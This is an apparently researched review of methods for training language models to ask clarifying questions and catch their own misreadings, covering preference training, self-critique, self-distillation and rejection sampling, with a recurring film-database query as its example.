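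They also trained a version that could either ask a clarifying question or answer directly. With Llama 2, its choices agreed with human judgments of ambiguity 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for random choices made at the same rate. It was better at identifying when it could safely answer without asking (61.9 percent against 55.4). It apparently learned more about when it was likely to be right than about when a request was ambiguous.

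### Comparing a question with no question

A question can lead to the right answer and still be unnecessary, since the model might have succeeded without it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, therefore measure the value of a question as a difference:

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

Here h is the conversation so far, and z is the piece of information to ask about. Q is the expected outcome if the model first asks about z. V is the expected outcome if the model continues as it normally would, which may include asking a question of its own choosing.

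Suppose an outcome scores 1 if the person gets the right films and 0 otherwise. If the model succeeds 30 percent of the time without help and 90 percent of the time after asking about the budget, that question is worth 0.6. A question about the decade that leaves the success rate at 30 percent is worth nothing. If the model later learns to show the results for both readings, it might satisfy the person 85 percent of the time without asking, and the budget question would then be worth only 0.05. So the value of a question depends on the model as well as the request, and it changes during training.

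To estimate the difference, CLEAT runs the same conversation several times from the same point, with the same hidden goal for the simulated user. In two runs the model continues normally, and in three it first asks a chosen question. Training then makes the model's behavior in a run more likely if the run went better than the average normal run, and less likely if it went worse. A small separate network, the controller, learns to predict the value of each question. It directs training toward promising questions, and once the model is in use, it has the model ask only when the predicted value is positive. When the researchers stopped updating the controller early, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six settings, which is consistent with the value of questions continuing to change.

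With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings. On travel-planning tasks it scored 63.7, against 50.5 for the best alternative and 26.7 for the untrained model. On IN3, which tests whether a model asks when an instruction is incomplete and proceeds when it isn't, CLEAT chose correctly 84.0 percent of the time, against 77.5 for the best alternative and 65.7 for the untrained model. Some other gains were too small to mean much. On telecom support tasks, for example, CLEAT scored 24.9 and the best alternative 24.2, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

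ACT did poorly in the same study. On IN3 it chose correctly 66.1 percent of the time, hardly better than the untrained model, and recovered slightly less of the missing information. But Huang and colleagues trained their version of ACT on a fixed set of preference pairs, without the steady supply of new failures that had helped so much in the original experiments, so the result is stronger evidence against fixed pairs than against ACT itself.

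### Ranking questions in advance

CLEAT needs a simulated user throughout training, which is expensive. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) instead prepared all the conversations before training. They started with 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. The models they tested, which ranged from 8 billion to more than 120 billion parameters, asked for clarification on fewer than 11 percent of those queries, and larger models did not clearly do better.

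The researchers then built a benchmark, VagueBench, by removing information from complete requests. One complete request asks for help summarizing an article in five bullet points that focus on the economic implications. A vaguer version keeps the details but replaces "summarize" with "work on", and the vaguest is just "Help me work on this article". Because the researchers know what they removed, they can check whether a model recovers it. Two human annotators judged that nearly all the vague versions called for a clarifying question, but they could see the complete requests, which may have made the gaps more obvious.

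The training method, DialogGRPO, compares several questions at each point in a conversation. An outside model that can see the missing information writes the candidates, and a simulated user replies to each. A question scores well if it reveals missing information and leads to a complete final answer without too many further turns. The trained model then imitates each question with a weight of

exp(Â / β)

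where Â is the question's score relative to the others in its group, measured in standard deviations, and β controls how strongly the scores matter. With β at 1, a question one standard deviation above the average gets a weight of 2.7, and one that far below gets 0.37. All the weights are positive, so training never pushes a bad question down directly. It becomes less likely only as better ones gain probability, which makes the method closer to selective imitation than to DPO.

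| Qwen3.5-27B | Asks when the goal is vague | Asks when goal and details are vague | Asks when the request is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompt that encourages questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the best conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt made the model ask for clarification of complete requests almost as often as vague ones, so it changed how often the model asked but hardly improved its judgment of when to ask. Training taught the model to tell the two kinds of request apart. Most of that improvement came from imitating good conversations, and ranking the questions added only about six points. The improvement was much smaller on AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions not used in training. There the trained model asked for clarification on 16.3 percent of the ambiguous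 questions, up from 1.1 percent. Another model, Gemma3-27B, reached 34.4 percent after the same training.

### Do the rejected responses have to be the model's own?

DialogGRPO worked well with questions written by another model, so a model can learn when to ask without training on its own mistakes. Penalties seem to depend more on using the model's own mistakes. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) describes training a model to act as a counselor in motivational interviewing, a way of helping people change their habits. When the rejected responses were scripted bad replies, the model learned through DPO to rank almost 80 percent of the training pairs correctly, but its behavior as a counselor did not change. The penalties had fallen on replies that it already avoided. Its behavior changed only when the researchers added its own failed replies, and it then became more responsive to clients but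 worse at keeping them focused on their goals.

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) warns that fixed pairs may also leave mistakes that develop partway through a response largely uncorrected. For instance, a model that opens a bracket before the first genre in the film query is then very likely to produce the both-genres reading. It will learn to recover from that start only if the training data include queries that begin that way.

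Wrong answers that the model didn't produce itself can still be useful if they are plausible. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* used the wrong options in multiple-choice tests. The researchers trained one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers and another on wrong ones, then picked the option that the first copy favored most relative to the second. This raised accuracy on science questions to 81 percent, compared with 66 percent for the first copy alone. Doubling the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points. But accuracy still reached about 70 percent when the wrong answers were replaced with sentences from an unrelated test, so some of the gain had little to do with specific mistakes. The method is also limited to choosing between given options, and cannot easily write a response.

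*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that write out solutions to math problems. Adding one nearly correct solution per problem as a negative example raised average accuracy by 2.0 points, while adding a clearly invalid one lowered it by 0.5. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose by 3.9 points with nearly correct negatives and fell by 4.0 with invalid ones.

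A developer can also manufacture plausible mistakes. In *SeaPO* (2025), Rao, Liao and colleagues have the model rewrite a correct answer to include a factual error, a logical error or a fabrication, then train it to prefer the original. This raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 36.2 to 55.0 percent, while ordinary preference data raised it only to 38.9. The same model lost 2 to 3 points on two mathematics tests and 5.6 on a reasoning test, but Qwen2.5-7B gained 9.3 points on the harder mathematics test. For the film request, the model might reproduce the misreading by adding the brackets to the correct query, but it might just as well change the budget to 30 million, which would make a pair unrelated to the misreading.

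Rejected responses from a weaker model are even less specific. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) gives the theory behind this practice and adds that a model can improve even when the preferred response is weak. *Olmo 3* (2025) used the practice when imitating good responses no longer helped. Pairing those responses with much worse ones made them useful again. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found much less benefit when all the pairs came from one stronger and one weaker model. Averaged over the model combinations in each experiment, benchmark scores changed by −0.1 to +0.8 points.

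Such pairs could improve the model in general but still fail on the film request. Even Llama 3-70B strongly favored readings of the both-genres kind, so the larger model may well misread the request too. If the smaller model makes the same mistake and also writes faulty SQL, training on the pair teaches the model to write valid SQL for the wrong reading.

Better scores after preference training therefore don't show that the model learned the intended distinction. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) tested this with mathematics problems, using responses from one model to train a larger one. Training the larger model to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones led to an average score of 57.3, while training it to prefer *incorrect* answers over correct ones led to 56.6. Whether the answers were right made little difference, so the model must have learned mostly from other features of the responses.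 An advantage of pairs made from misreadings is that the two responses can differ only in the reading, as the two film queries do.

### Knowing when to ask and knowing what was meant

ACT's results on database queries show that a model can choose correctly between asking and answering but still write the wrong query. Chen and colleagues built AmbigSQL by making clear database requests ambiguous. With 250 training conversations, models trained with fine-tuning, ordinary DPO or ACT all chose correctly between asking and answering at least 99.8 percent of the time. Yet only 47 to 52 percent of the final queries returned the right result, a problem that a developer who checked only whether the model asked would have missed. Many of the failures were probably due to weak SQL skills, since fine-tuning on all 14,000 conversations raised the figure to 63 percent.

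Asking is also only the first step in finding out what someone wants. On AskMind, a set of problems with missing information, CLEAT resolved every missing point in 34.9 percent of cases. It answered 48.4 percent correctly, so it must sometimes have reached the right answer by supplying missing information itself.

If the model knows nothing else about the person, it should respond to the film request with a question, and learning to do so is an improvement. But suppose the person said earlier, "I'll watch any horror film, but I only like thrillers with a decent budget." A model that understood this would immediately write the query that applies the budget condition only to thrillers, while one that had learned to ask whenever a list ends in a condition would still ask. Composer, a coding model trained on live users' reactions, learned to ask too many questions. VagueBench's complete requests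 provide some protection against this, but each request states everything the model needs, so the model doesn't have to infer anything from the earlier conversation.

Learning to ask may also leave the original bias in place. A model that now asks about the budget instead of writing the both-genres query might write that query again when it can't ask questions, for example in an automated system with no user present. A direct test would forbid questions, provide enough context to settle the meaning, and check which reading the model chooses.

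### Users who always know what they want

All these training methods rely on simulated users who know exactly what they want and say so when asked. In VagueBench, the simulated user has a list of hidden facts with a reply prepared for each. If the hidden budget for a restaurant is about $120 per person, the user gives that figure in answer to any question about price. If a question matches nothing on the list, the user gives a reply such as "you decide for me". The researchers describe their gains as a likely upper bound on what the method can achieve with cooperative users.

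*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens without this assumption. The simulated users in its benchmark, Drift-Bench++, leave out requirements, believe false things or express themselves indirectly. They also run out of patience and sometimes change their minds without saying so, occasionally because of a question the model asked. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the tasks when it never asked questions, when it used a plain method called Just Ask, and when it used the best method for each setting.

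| Setting | Never asks | Just Ask | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 52.5% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| Retail support | 49.9% | 67.6% | 71.6% |
| Airline support | 46.6% | 55.3% | 59.5% |

Asking questions helped a great deal in retail support but very little in shopping. With Just Ask, the shopping agent recovered only about a third of the hidden requirements. It succeeded without learning all the requirements in 31 percent of tasks, and after learning all of them in only 19 percent. The study did not include ACT, CLEAT or DialogGRPO, so it can't show how well their training would work with such users.

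Such difficulties are common outside simulations. Zhang and colleagues also analyzed 16,596 conversations with a deployed agent over ten weeks. Among the conversations on which two automated judges agreed, 23.7 percent showed some mismatch between what the user said and what they wanted. These conversations took more steps and received lower ratings.

Unclear replies would also distort the training data. Suppose the model asks whether the budget applies to both genres, and a user who wants it to apply only to thrillers absentmindedly says yes. The model then writes a query that applies the budget to both, which doesn't match the intended result. ACT would mark the whole exchange as rejected and make the model less likely to ask a sensible question.

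## Experiments with self-critique: can a model notice its own misreading?

In self-critique, the model judges its own answer without asking the user. This avoids the risk of an absentminded reply, but only the user knows which films they wanted.

### From Constitutional AI to self-distillation

*Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, made the method widely known. The researchers used it to make a chatbot less harmful. The model answered a provocative request, criticized its answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In a later stage, a model chose the better of two responses according to the principles. The researchers trained another model on these choices to score responses, and used its scores as the reward for further training.

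Small models revised their answers less well when they didn't criticize them first, but large models did about as well without the critiques. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its original answers. A better revision therefore doesn't prove that the model found the fault. A model can make almost any answer less harmful by being more cautious, but it can't use a general rule like that to work out which genres a budget applies to. *Constitutional AI* still relied on human comparisons for helpfulness, which includes doing what the person meant.

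A newer form of the loop, self-distillation, trains the model on its original answer instead of a rewritten one. The same model plays two roles. The student sees only the request x, while the teacher also sees some context c, such as a critique of the student's answer. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's by reducing

L = E_{y ~ π(·|x)} [ D( π(y|x) ‖ π(y|x, c) ) ]

where y is an answer sampled from the student and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The teacher's side stays fixed during each step. With a standard choice of D, training pushes each token of the answer up or down by how much the critique changes the logarithm of its probability, the same score that Kleine Buening and colleagues compute from a user's follow-up message.

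Suppose the student gives the opening bracket in the film query a probability of 0.70. If the critique explains that the budget applies only to thrillers, the teacher might give the bracket 0.10, for a score of −1.95. If the critique approves the query, the teacher might give it 0.95, for a score of +0.31, so training would reinforce the misreading.

### When the critic shares the model's reading

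A critic that misreads the request the same way as the model will approve the wrong answer. Suppose the person wants the budget to apply only to thrillers, but 70 percent of the time the model writes a query that applies it to both genres, and 30 percent of the time it writes the right query. The critic, which is the same model, reads the request afresh with the same tendencies and approves any query that matches its own reading.

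The critic then approves a wrong query in 49 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.7) and a right one in 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3). If the model learns to imitate the approved answers, its misreading rate rises from 70 to 84 percent. Another round, with the updated model as critic, raises it to 97 percent. The rejected answers are no better as negative examples, because the critic rejects right and wrong queries equally often, in 21 percent of cases each.

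This arithmetic assumes that the answer doesn't influence how the critic reads the request. Seeing the answer might help the critic notice another reading, or it might make the reading behind the answer seem natural. Either way, with two possible readings, training on approved answers helps only if the critic judges correctly more than half the time.

Agents that test their own programs have the same problem. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 runs in which agents submitted faulty engineering code. In 71 of them, the code and the agent's own checks shared an assumption or error that the agent never validated. The model Kimi K3, for example, misread a parameter and built the misreading into both its code and its tests. The count is uncertain because three AI judges assigned identical labels to only 104 of the 249 runs, and a fourth model decided the rest.

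*VerifierBench* (2026) calls a similar pattern "confirmatory self-testing". It looked at 16 programs that AI agents had written to check other agents' work, all of which imposed requirements that the task didn't justify. In eight cases, the agent had tested its checker only on solutions that already met the unjustified requirement. Another checker treated an omitted optional setting as empty when it should have used the default value, and every test of a correct solution happened to supply that setting. More tests of this kind would not have revealed the errors. In the film example, this would be like testing the query only on a database in which every horror film cost 20 million.

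### Errors that a model misses in its own answers

Models can also be worse at correcting their own errors than other people's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave models the same error in two positions. In one version, the user's message contained the error (for instance, that 1 + 1 is 3). In the other, the error appeared in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. A model that corrects the user's error but not its own can't be short of the necessary knowledge. Tsui defines the blind spot as

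1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models that answer without a long reasoning stage. At that level, a model that recovered from 90 percent of the user's errors would recover from only about 32 percent of its own.

One remedy is to show the model its answer as if someone else had written it. Many critique loops already do something close to this by putting the answer into a new prompt. But the 64.5 percent figure comes from errors that Tsui planted. When models were shown real errors they had made and left uncorrected, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct many of the others. Changing the apparent author of a misreading also doesn't tell the model what the person meant.

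Reconsidering an answer seems to be partly a habit that models learn in training. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent without any training. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections reduced it by 76.0 percent. The tests were mathematical, but over 98 percent of the examples were not, so the habit carried over to a new subject. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot. The leading models now work this way, so failing to reconsider is probably a smaller problem for them than a misreading that the critic shares.

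### Using a different model as the critic

A different model helps catch a misreading only if it makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, this grading counted shared errors as correct and so overrated models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company.

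Adding more critics doesn't solve the problem either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. If three critics approve the both-genres query, they may agree only because all three find that reading natural. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the judges' shared mistakes before relying on their votes.

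Some of these shared mistakes may come from how judges read language. Jev, a specialized grading model, comes with a warning that it may read scope and negation too literally. (Scope is how much of a sentence a phrase applies to, which is what is unclear about the budget.) In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even though the researchers had told them to pay attention to scope and negation. Other explanations are possible, such as a tendency to avoid top grades, and the data can't show which is right.

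Other evidence suggests that checking is easier than answering. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied programming problems and logic puzzles. Models that solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems judged 76 to 91 percent of proposed answers correctly. A critic that approved every answer would be right only about 60 to 74 percent of the time, so the models were detecting real errors. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic made a weaker judge 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less likely to endorse a wrong answer. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where judges often repeated its objection without checking it.

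These results may not extend to misreadings. On the logic puzzles, most errors came from adopting the proposer's framing of the problem, which is much like sharing a misreading. In at least one of the programming debates, the critic and the judge had instructions to accept any reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous problem, so a critic that followed them would have had to approve either film query.

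Developers should also test models directly as critics instead of choosing the one that answers best. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs most often, in 87.1 percent of attempts. But only 49.9 percent of the tests it wrote both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 82.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

### Recognizing ambiguity without acting on it

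A critic could instead judge only whether a request is ambiguous, which doesn't require knowing what the person meant. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. They asked each model to judge whether the questions were ambiguous, and separately to answer them. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked for clarification of ambiguous questions |
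|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

Most of the models often recognized ambiguity when asked about it, but almost never mentioned it when answering. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers and so teaches models not to mention ambiguity they can recognize, though they didn't test this explanation. Some models have neurons that signal ambiguity, so the information may be present inside a model without affecting its answer.

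The models' judgments look less impressive on clear questions. GPT-4.1 called more than half of them ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished clear questions from ambiguous ones. If a developer used GPT-4.1's verdicts to penalize direct answers to "ambiguous" questions, about half of the direct answers to clear questions would also become negative examples. A model trained on them could easily learn to ask too many clarifying questions. All these models are old by now, and newer ones may judge better.

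Comparing several answers from the same model can also reveal ambiguity. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) showed models ten of their own answers to a question and had them decide whether to answer, ask for clarification or decline. By default, the six models asked for clarification or declined on only 3 percent of questions. With the best prompt for each model, seeing their own answers raised accuracy by an average of 12.4 points, partly because the models declined questions they would have got wrong.

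The method was much less successful at identifying ambiguity. Depending on the model, 55 to 64 percent of the questions chosen for clarification were ambiguous, compared with 52 to 55 percent of those answered directly. Some models mistook their own factual errors for ambiguity. When their answers named different actors in the same role, for example, they inferred that there were several adaptations of the film. The method also has little to compare when a model is strongly biased toward one reading, since all ten answers may share it.

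### A step-by-step critique as a training signal

Even a correct critique may not change the answer. In *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), one model reviews another's solutions to math problems. Requiring the solver to begin by acknowledging the reviewer's point did not make it more likely to act on that point. Self-distillation does not rely on a written revision, because it trains on how the critique changes the model's probabilities.

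*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared three ways of training Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on difficult math problems. One used a binary reward based on whether the final answer was correct. The other two used self-distillation, giving the teacher either a reference solution or a step-by-step critique as context. A separate, much larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the critiques and received no training itself. The table shows results from 12 attempts at each of 30 test problems.

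| Training signal | Average accuracy | Most common answer correct | At least one answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

Average accuracy was 16.11 points higher with the critique than with the binary reward, and 5.27 points higher than with the reference solution. Kara and Ersoy took these scores from the best point in each training run, which they chose separately for each column using the test problems. By the end of training, self-distillation's lead over the binary reward was only about 8 points. The last column covers 30 problems, and the critique's advantage over the reference solution there is one problem.

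The comparison with the reference solution is more informative. In both self-distillation runs, the teacher used the model's reasoning mode and the student did not, so the student could also learn from that difference. The binary-reward run had no teacher, so some of the 16.11 points may not come from the critique.

Kara and Ersoy explain the critique's advantage by looking at individual tokens. A reference solution usually takes a different route or uses different notation, so the teacher's scores were negative almost everywhere, even when the student's whole answer was correct. The critique copied the student's correct steps and rewrote only the mistake and what followed, so correct steps received positive scores and the negative scores clustered around the error. For the film request, such a critique would repeat the model's genre and budget conditions exactly and change only the brackets.

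But this experiment does not show that a model can find its own misreading. The critic saw the reference solution, and Kara and Ersoy kept only problems that the critic could solve. The equivalent for the film request would be to give the critic the thrillers-only query and ask it to explain where the model's query differs. That could be a good way to use a correction, but somebody must still supply it.

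### Quoting a mistake to warn against it

A critique that quotes a student's mistake can also teach the student to repeat it. When Kara and Ersoy's critic repeated the student's wrong step in full and then corrected it, the teacher's scores became overwhelmingly positive, including at the error. They suspect that the teacher was copying the quoted text, because models have internal mechanisms that continue a familiar passage as it continued before. When the critic said only "This step is correct", the teacher had no text to copy, so it drifted toward other wording and gave correct steps negative scores.

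The danger is greater if a developer fine-tunes a model on the whole critique. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on insecure code, with and without warnings such as "DO NOT USE", and then asked it to write new programs.

| Training data | Programs with insecure code |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Insecure code | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% |
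| Written descriptions of the flaws | 33.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

Every program from the model trained on warnings included the warning text. The model had apparently learned that insecure code follows a warning, and it reproduced both. Ordinary fine-tuning encourages this because it makes every token in an example more likely, regardless of how the surrounding text describes it. After training, instructing the model to write secure code didn't help.

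The study is small, however. All the percentages in the table are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 programs per condition. If so, the difference between training with and without warnings was two programs, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The study also covers only code and models with up to 3 billion parameters. Larger models may understand such warnings better.

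Tsui's results show that training on text with mistakes can also be useful, since the examples that reduced the blind spot contained errors followed by corrections. But Tsui measured whether models recovered from an error, while Enkhbayar measured whether they made one. Training on a full record of the film request (the both-genres query, the critique and the revision) might make a model better at fixing that query but also more likely to write it. A developer can avoid the second effect by leaving the wrong query out of the text the model learns to produce, or by using it as the rejected response in a preference pair.

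### Testing the critic and the trained model

To test whether a critic detects misreadings, researchers need requests whose meaning they know. They could put the film request after a remark that makes its meaning clear, such as the earlier one about liking only thrillers with a decent budget. They would show the critic the remark but not the intended query. The critic should reject the both-genres query for this request and accept it for the counterpart request, "both with a 20M budget".

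It matters both how many misreadings the critic misses and how many correct answers it rejects. Suppose the model misreads 70 percent of requests, and the critic rejects 60 percent of the misreadings and 10 percent of the correct answers. Then 93 percent of the rejected answers are real misreadings, and they would make good negative examples. If the critic rejected 60 percent of both, only 70 percent of the rejected answers would be misreadings, the same as if they were chosen at random.

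Accurate verdicts still don't guarantee a better model, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge about their own labels. Researchers would also have to compare the model's first answers before and after training, without a critic or a prompt to revise. A model that still writes the both-genres query and fixes it only when told to check has learned to correct the misreading but not to avoid it. A reasoning model can start from the wrong reading and correct itself before it answers, so a correct first answer doesn't show that it avoided the misreading. Researchers would need to examine its reasoning as well.

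Researchers should also train a copy of the model on the same answers with the verdicts shuffled. In the earlier mathematics experiment, training a model to prefer incorrect answers raised its scores almost as much as training it to prefer correct ones. If shuffled verdicts improve first answers to the film request just as much as real ones, the improvement didn't come from the critic's ability to recognize a misreading.

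## Experiments with rejection sampling and with penalties alone

In rejection sampling, the model learns by imitating its own good answers. The developer only needs a way to recognize those answers, and doesn't need a critic to explain what went wrong in the others.

### The algorithm

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, divide the method into three steps:

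1. Sample several responses to each request, usually from the current model.
2. Score the responses and keep those with the highest score, which are normally the ones that pass a check.
3. Fine-tune the model to increase the sum of log π(y|x) over the kept responses.

The developer can then repeat the steps with the updated model.

Suppose again that the model responds to the film request with the query for both genres with probability 0.70, a clarifying question with probability 0.25, and the correct query, for thrillers only, with probability 0.05. The chance that eight samples include the correct query is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take 59 samples.

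If fine-tuning on a single right query takes a step of size 1 on the three logits, it raises that query's probability from 0.05 to 0.19, whereas one penalty on the both-genres query raises it only to 0.06. After the fine-tuning step, the next eight samples have an 82 percent chance of including the right query. But 66 percent of first batches contain no right query to fine-tune on, so the model learns nothing from the request.

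The training data therefore favor requests that the model already understands. If the model reads a request correctly half the time, eight samples yield four examples on average, whereas the film request yields 0.4. A developer can limit the number of examples per request, but that doesn't help with requests that yield none.

*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that rejection sampling is a special case of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for kept responses and 0 for the rest. Giving the discarded responses a reward of −1 instead would make them negative examples.

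### Keeping the conversations that helped

Rejection sampling can also teach a model to ask questions. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) defines a good question as one whose answer makes the desired response more likely. GPT-4 wrote the desired responses to 550 everyday requests, personalizing them for invented people such as an astrophysicist living in the Andes. The model in training, Mistral 7B, saw only the request and questioned a second model, which played the person, for up to three turns.

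The researchers simulated ten conversations for each combination of request and person. They kept the conversation that led the original Mistral to give GPT-4's response the highest probability, then fine-tuned Mistral on its own questions and final response. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 72 percent of new requests from new people. When other models played the person, the highest figures were 65 and 62 percent.

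Better questions explain only part of the gain. When the trained model asked the questions and the original model wrote the final response, the win rate reached 57 percent and then fell back to 50. Much of the improvement apparently came from learning to use the replies. Training on the questions alone made the model worse, because it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. Training on GPT-4's responses made the model invent personal details.

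Andukuri and colleagues trained the model on the best of ten conversations for every request, even if it had misunderstood the request in all ten. The target responses are also an imperfect guide to what people meant. The response written for the astrophysicist, who wanted help preparing for a job interview, mentions that sailing calms her, so a question about hobbies could score well even if it did nothing to clarify the request.

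STaR-GATE couldn't teach the model when not to ask, since every training conversation contained a question. Later methods tend to add reinforcement learning to teach this. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) first fine-tunes a model on conversations with questions, then uses a simulated user and rewards to teach it to judge whether a question is necessary. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards a model for asking the right question at the right time, using 25,000 synthetic conversations, and finds that the model also completes more tasks. Fine-tuning alone can still improve the questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), it raised a Gemma model's score on Rouge, which measures word overlap with a reference text, from 0.40 to 0.68.

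Rejection sampling is still used as an intermediate stage. The conversational agent in *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) spoke a median of 114 words before the user had finished, mostly repeating its clarifying questions whenever it heard a little more of the request. The researchers first fine-tuned it on conversations that passed automatic checks, then used reinforcement learning.

### When the right reading never appears

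More samples help only if the right reading has a reasonable chance of appearing. If its probability is 0.001 instead of 0.05, eight samples will include it less than 1 percent of the time, and 100 samples only about 10 percent of the time. Experiments with IntentRL, a training method for ambiguous requests, showed that repeated sampling does not recover the alternative readings.

A developer could supply the missing example by giving the model a hint. STaR, the method that inspired STaR-GATE, shows the model the correct answer to a hard problem and has it write reasoning that leads there. For the film request, the developer could tell the model that the budget applies only to thrillers, collect the query it writes, and then train it to produce that query without the hint. But unless something else in the conversation shows what the person meant, this would only teach the model to prefer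 the thrillers-only reading.

### Right answers from wrong readings

A wrong reading can also pass the check, because the two film queries return the same list from some databases. If this happens in one database out of five, 5 percent of sampled queries are right and pass, while 14 percent (0.70 × 0.20) are misreadings that pass, so 74 percent of the accepted queries are misreadings. Fine-tuning on them would strengthen the misreading. With these probabilities, misreadings outnumber right queries among those accepted whenever the two queries return the same list from more than about 7 percent of databases.

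Databases chosen so that the two readings give different results, like Ambrosia's, prevent a misreading from producing the correct answer by accident, as long as someone has thought of both readings. Such accidents are harder to prevent when the answer is a single number or a choice among four options, since there are more ways to reach it. If one occurs and the model has written out its reasoning, the fine-tuning data will include the misreading along with the correct answer.

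Commonly used checks accept many wrong answers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Qwen3-4B by comparing checks that take little compute with complete ones.

| Problems | Cheap check | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | A few example tests | 20.7% | 91.3% |
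| LiveCodeBench | A few example tests | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| TACO | A few example tests | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | Format and permitted values | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench | The model's own review | 46.3% | 12.5% |

On TACO, a set of difficult programming problems, the tests rejected nearly nine in ten wrong programs, but most accepted programs were still wrong because the model rarely wrote a correct one. A strongly biased model would produce the same imbalance on the film request. The ZebraLogic check is the most similar to one that misses misreadings, because it doesn't use the puzzle's clues and so can accept a well-formed solution to a different puzzle. The researchers did not record how many of these errors came from misunderstanding the problem, and most were probably ordinary mistakes in programming or reasoning.

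### Does rejection sampling match full reinforcement learning?

In some experiments, discarding failures works almost as well as penalizing them. Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, with four samples per problem, and averaged its accuracy on three tests. Before this training, the model scored 23.6 percent. Plain rejection sampling raised this to 52.3 percent, and a version that corrected for samples from slightly outdated models and limited the size of each update reached 56.1 percent. GRPO, which also penalizes wrong answers, reached 56.3 percent. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the improved version of rejection sampling scored 27.6 percent and GRPO scored 28.4 percent.

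Rejection sampling improved the model faster than GRPO at first, but progress slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. By then, the entropy of the model trained with rejection sampling (a measure of how widely it spreads probability over different responses) had fallen sharply. The model kept producing similar solutions, so it had fewer new successes to learn from.

Penalties did not always help. A simpler method, which gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, scored 24.2 on the Llama model, below plain rejection sampling at 25.9. Most of the damage came from problems on which all four samples were wrong, and leaving those problems out helped a lot. GRPO leaves them out automatically because it compares each response with the average for its group. If all the responses fail equally, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from them.

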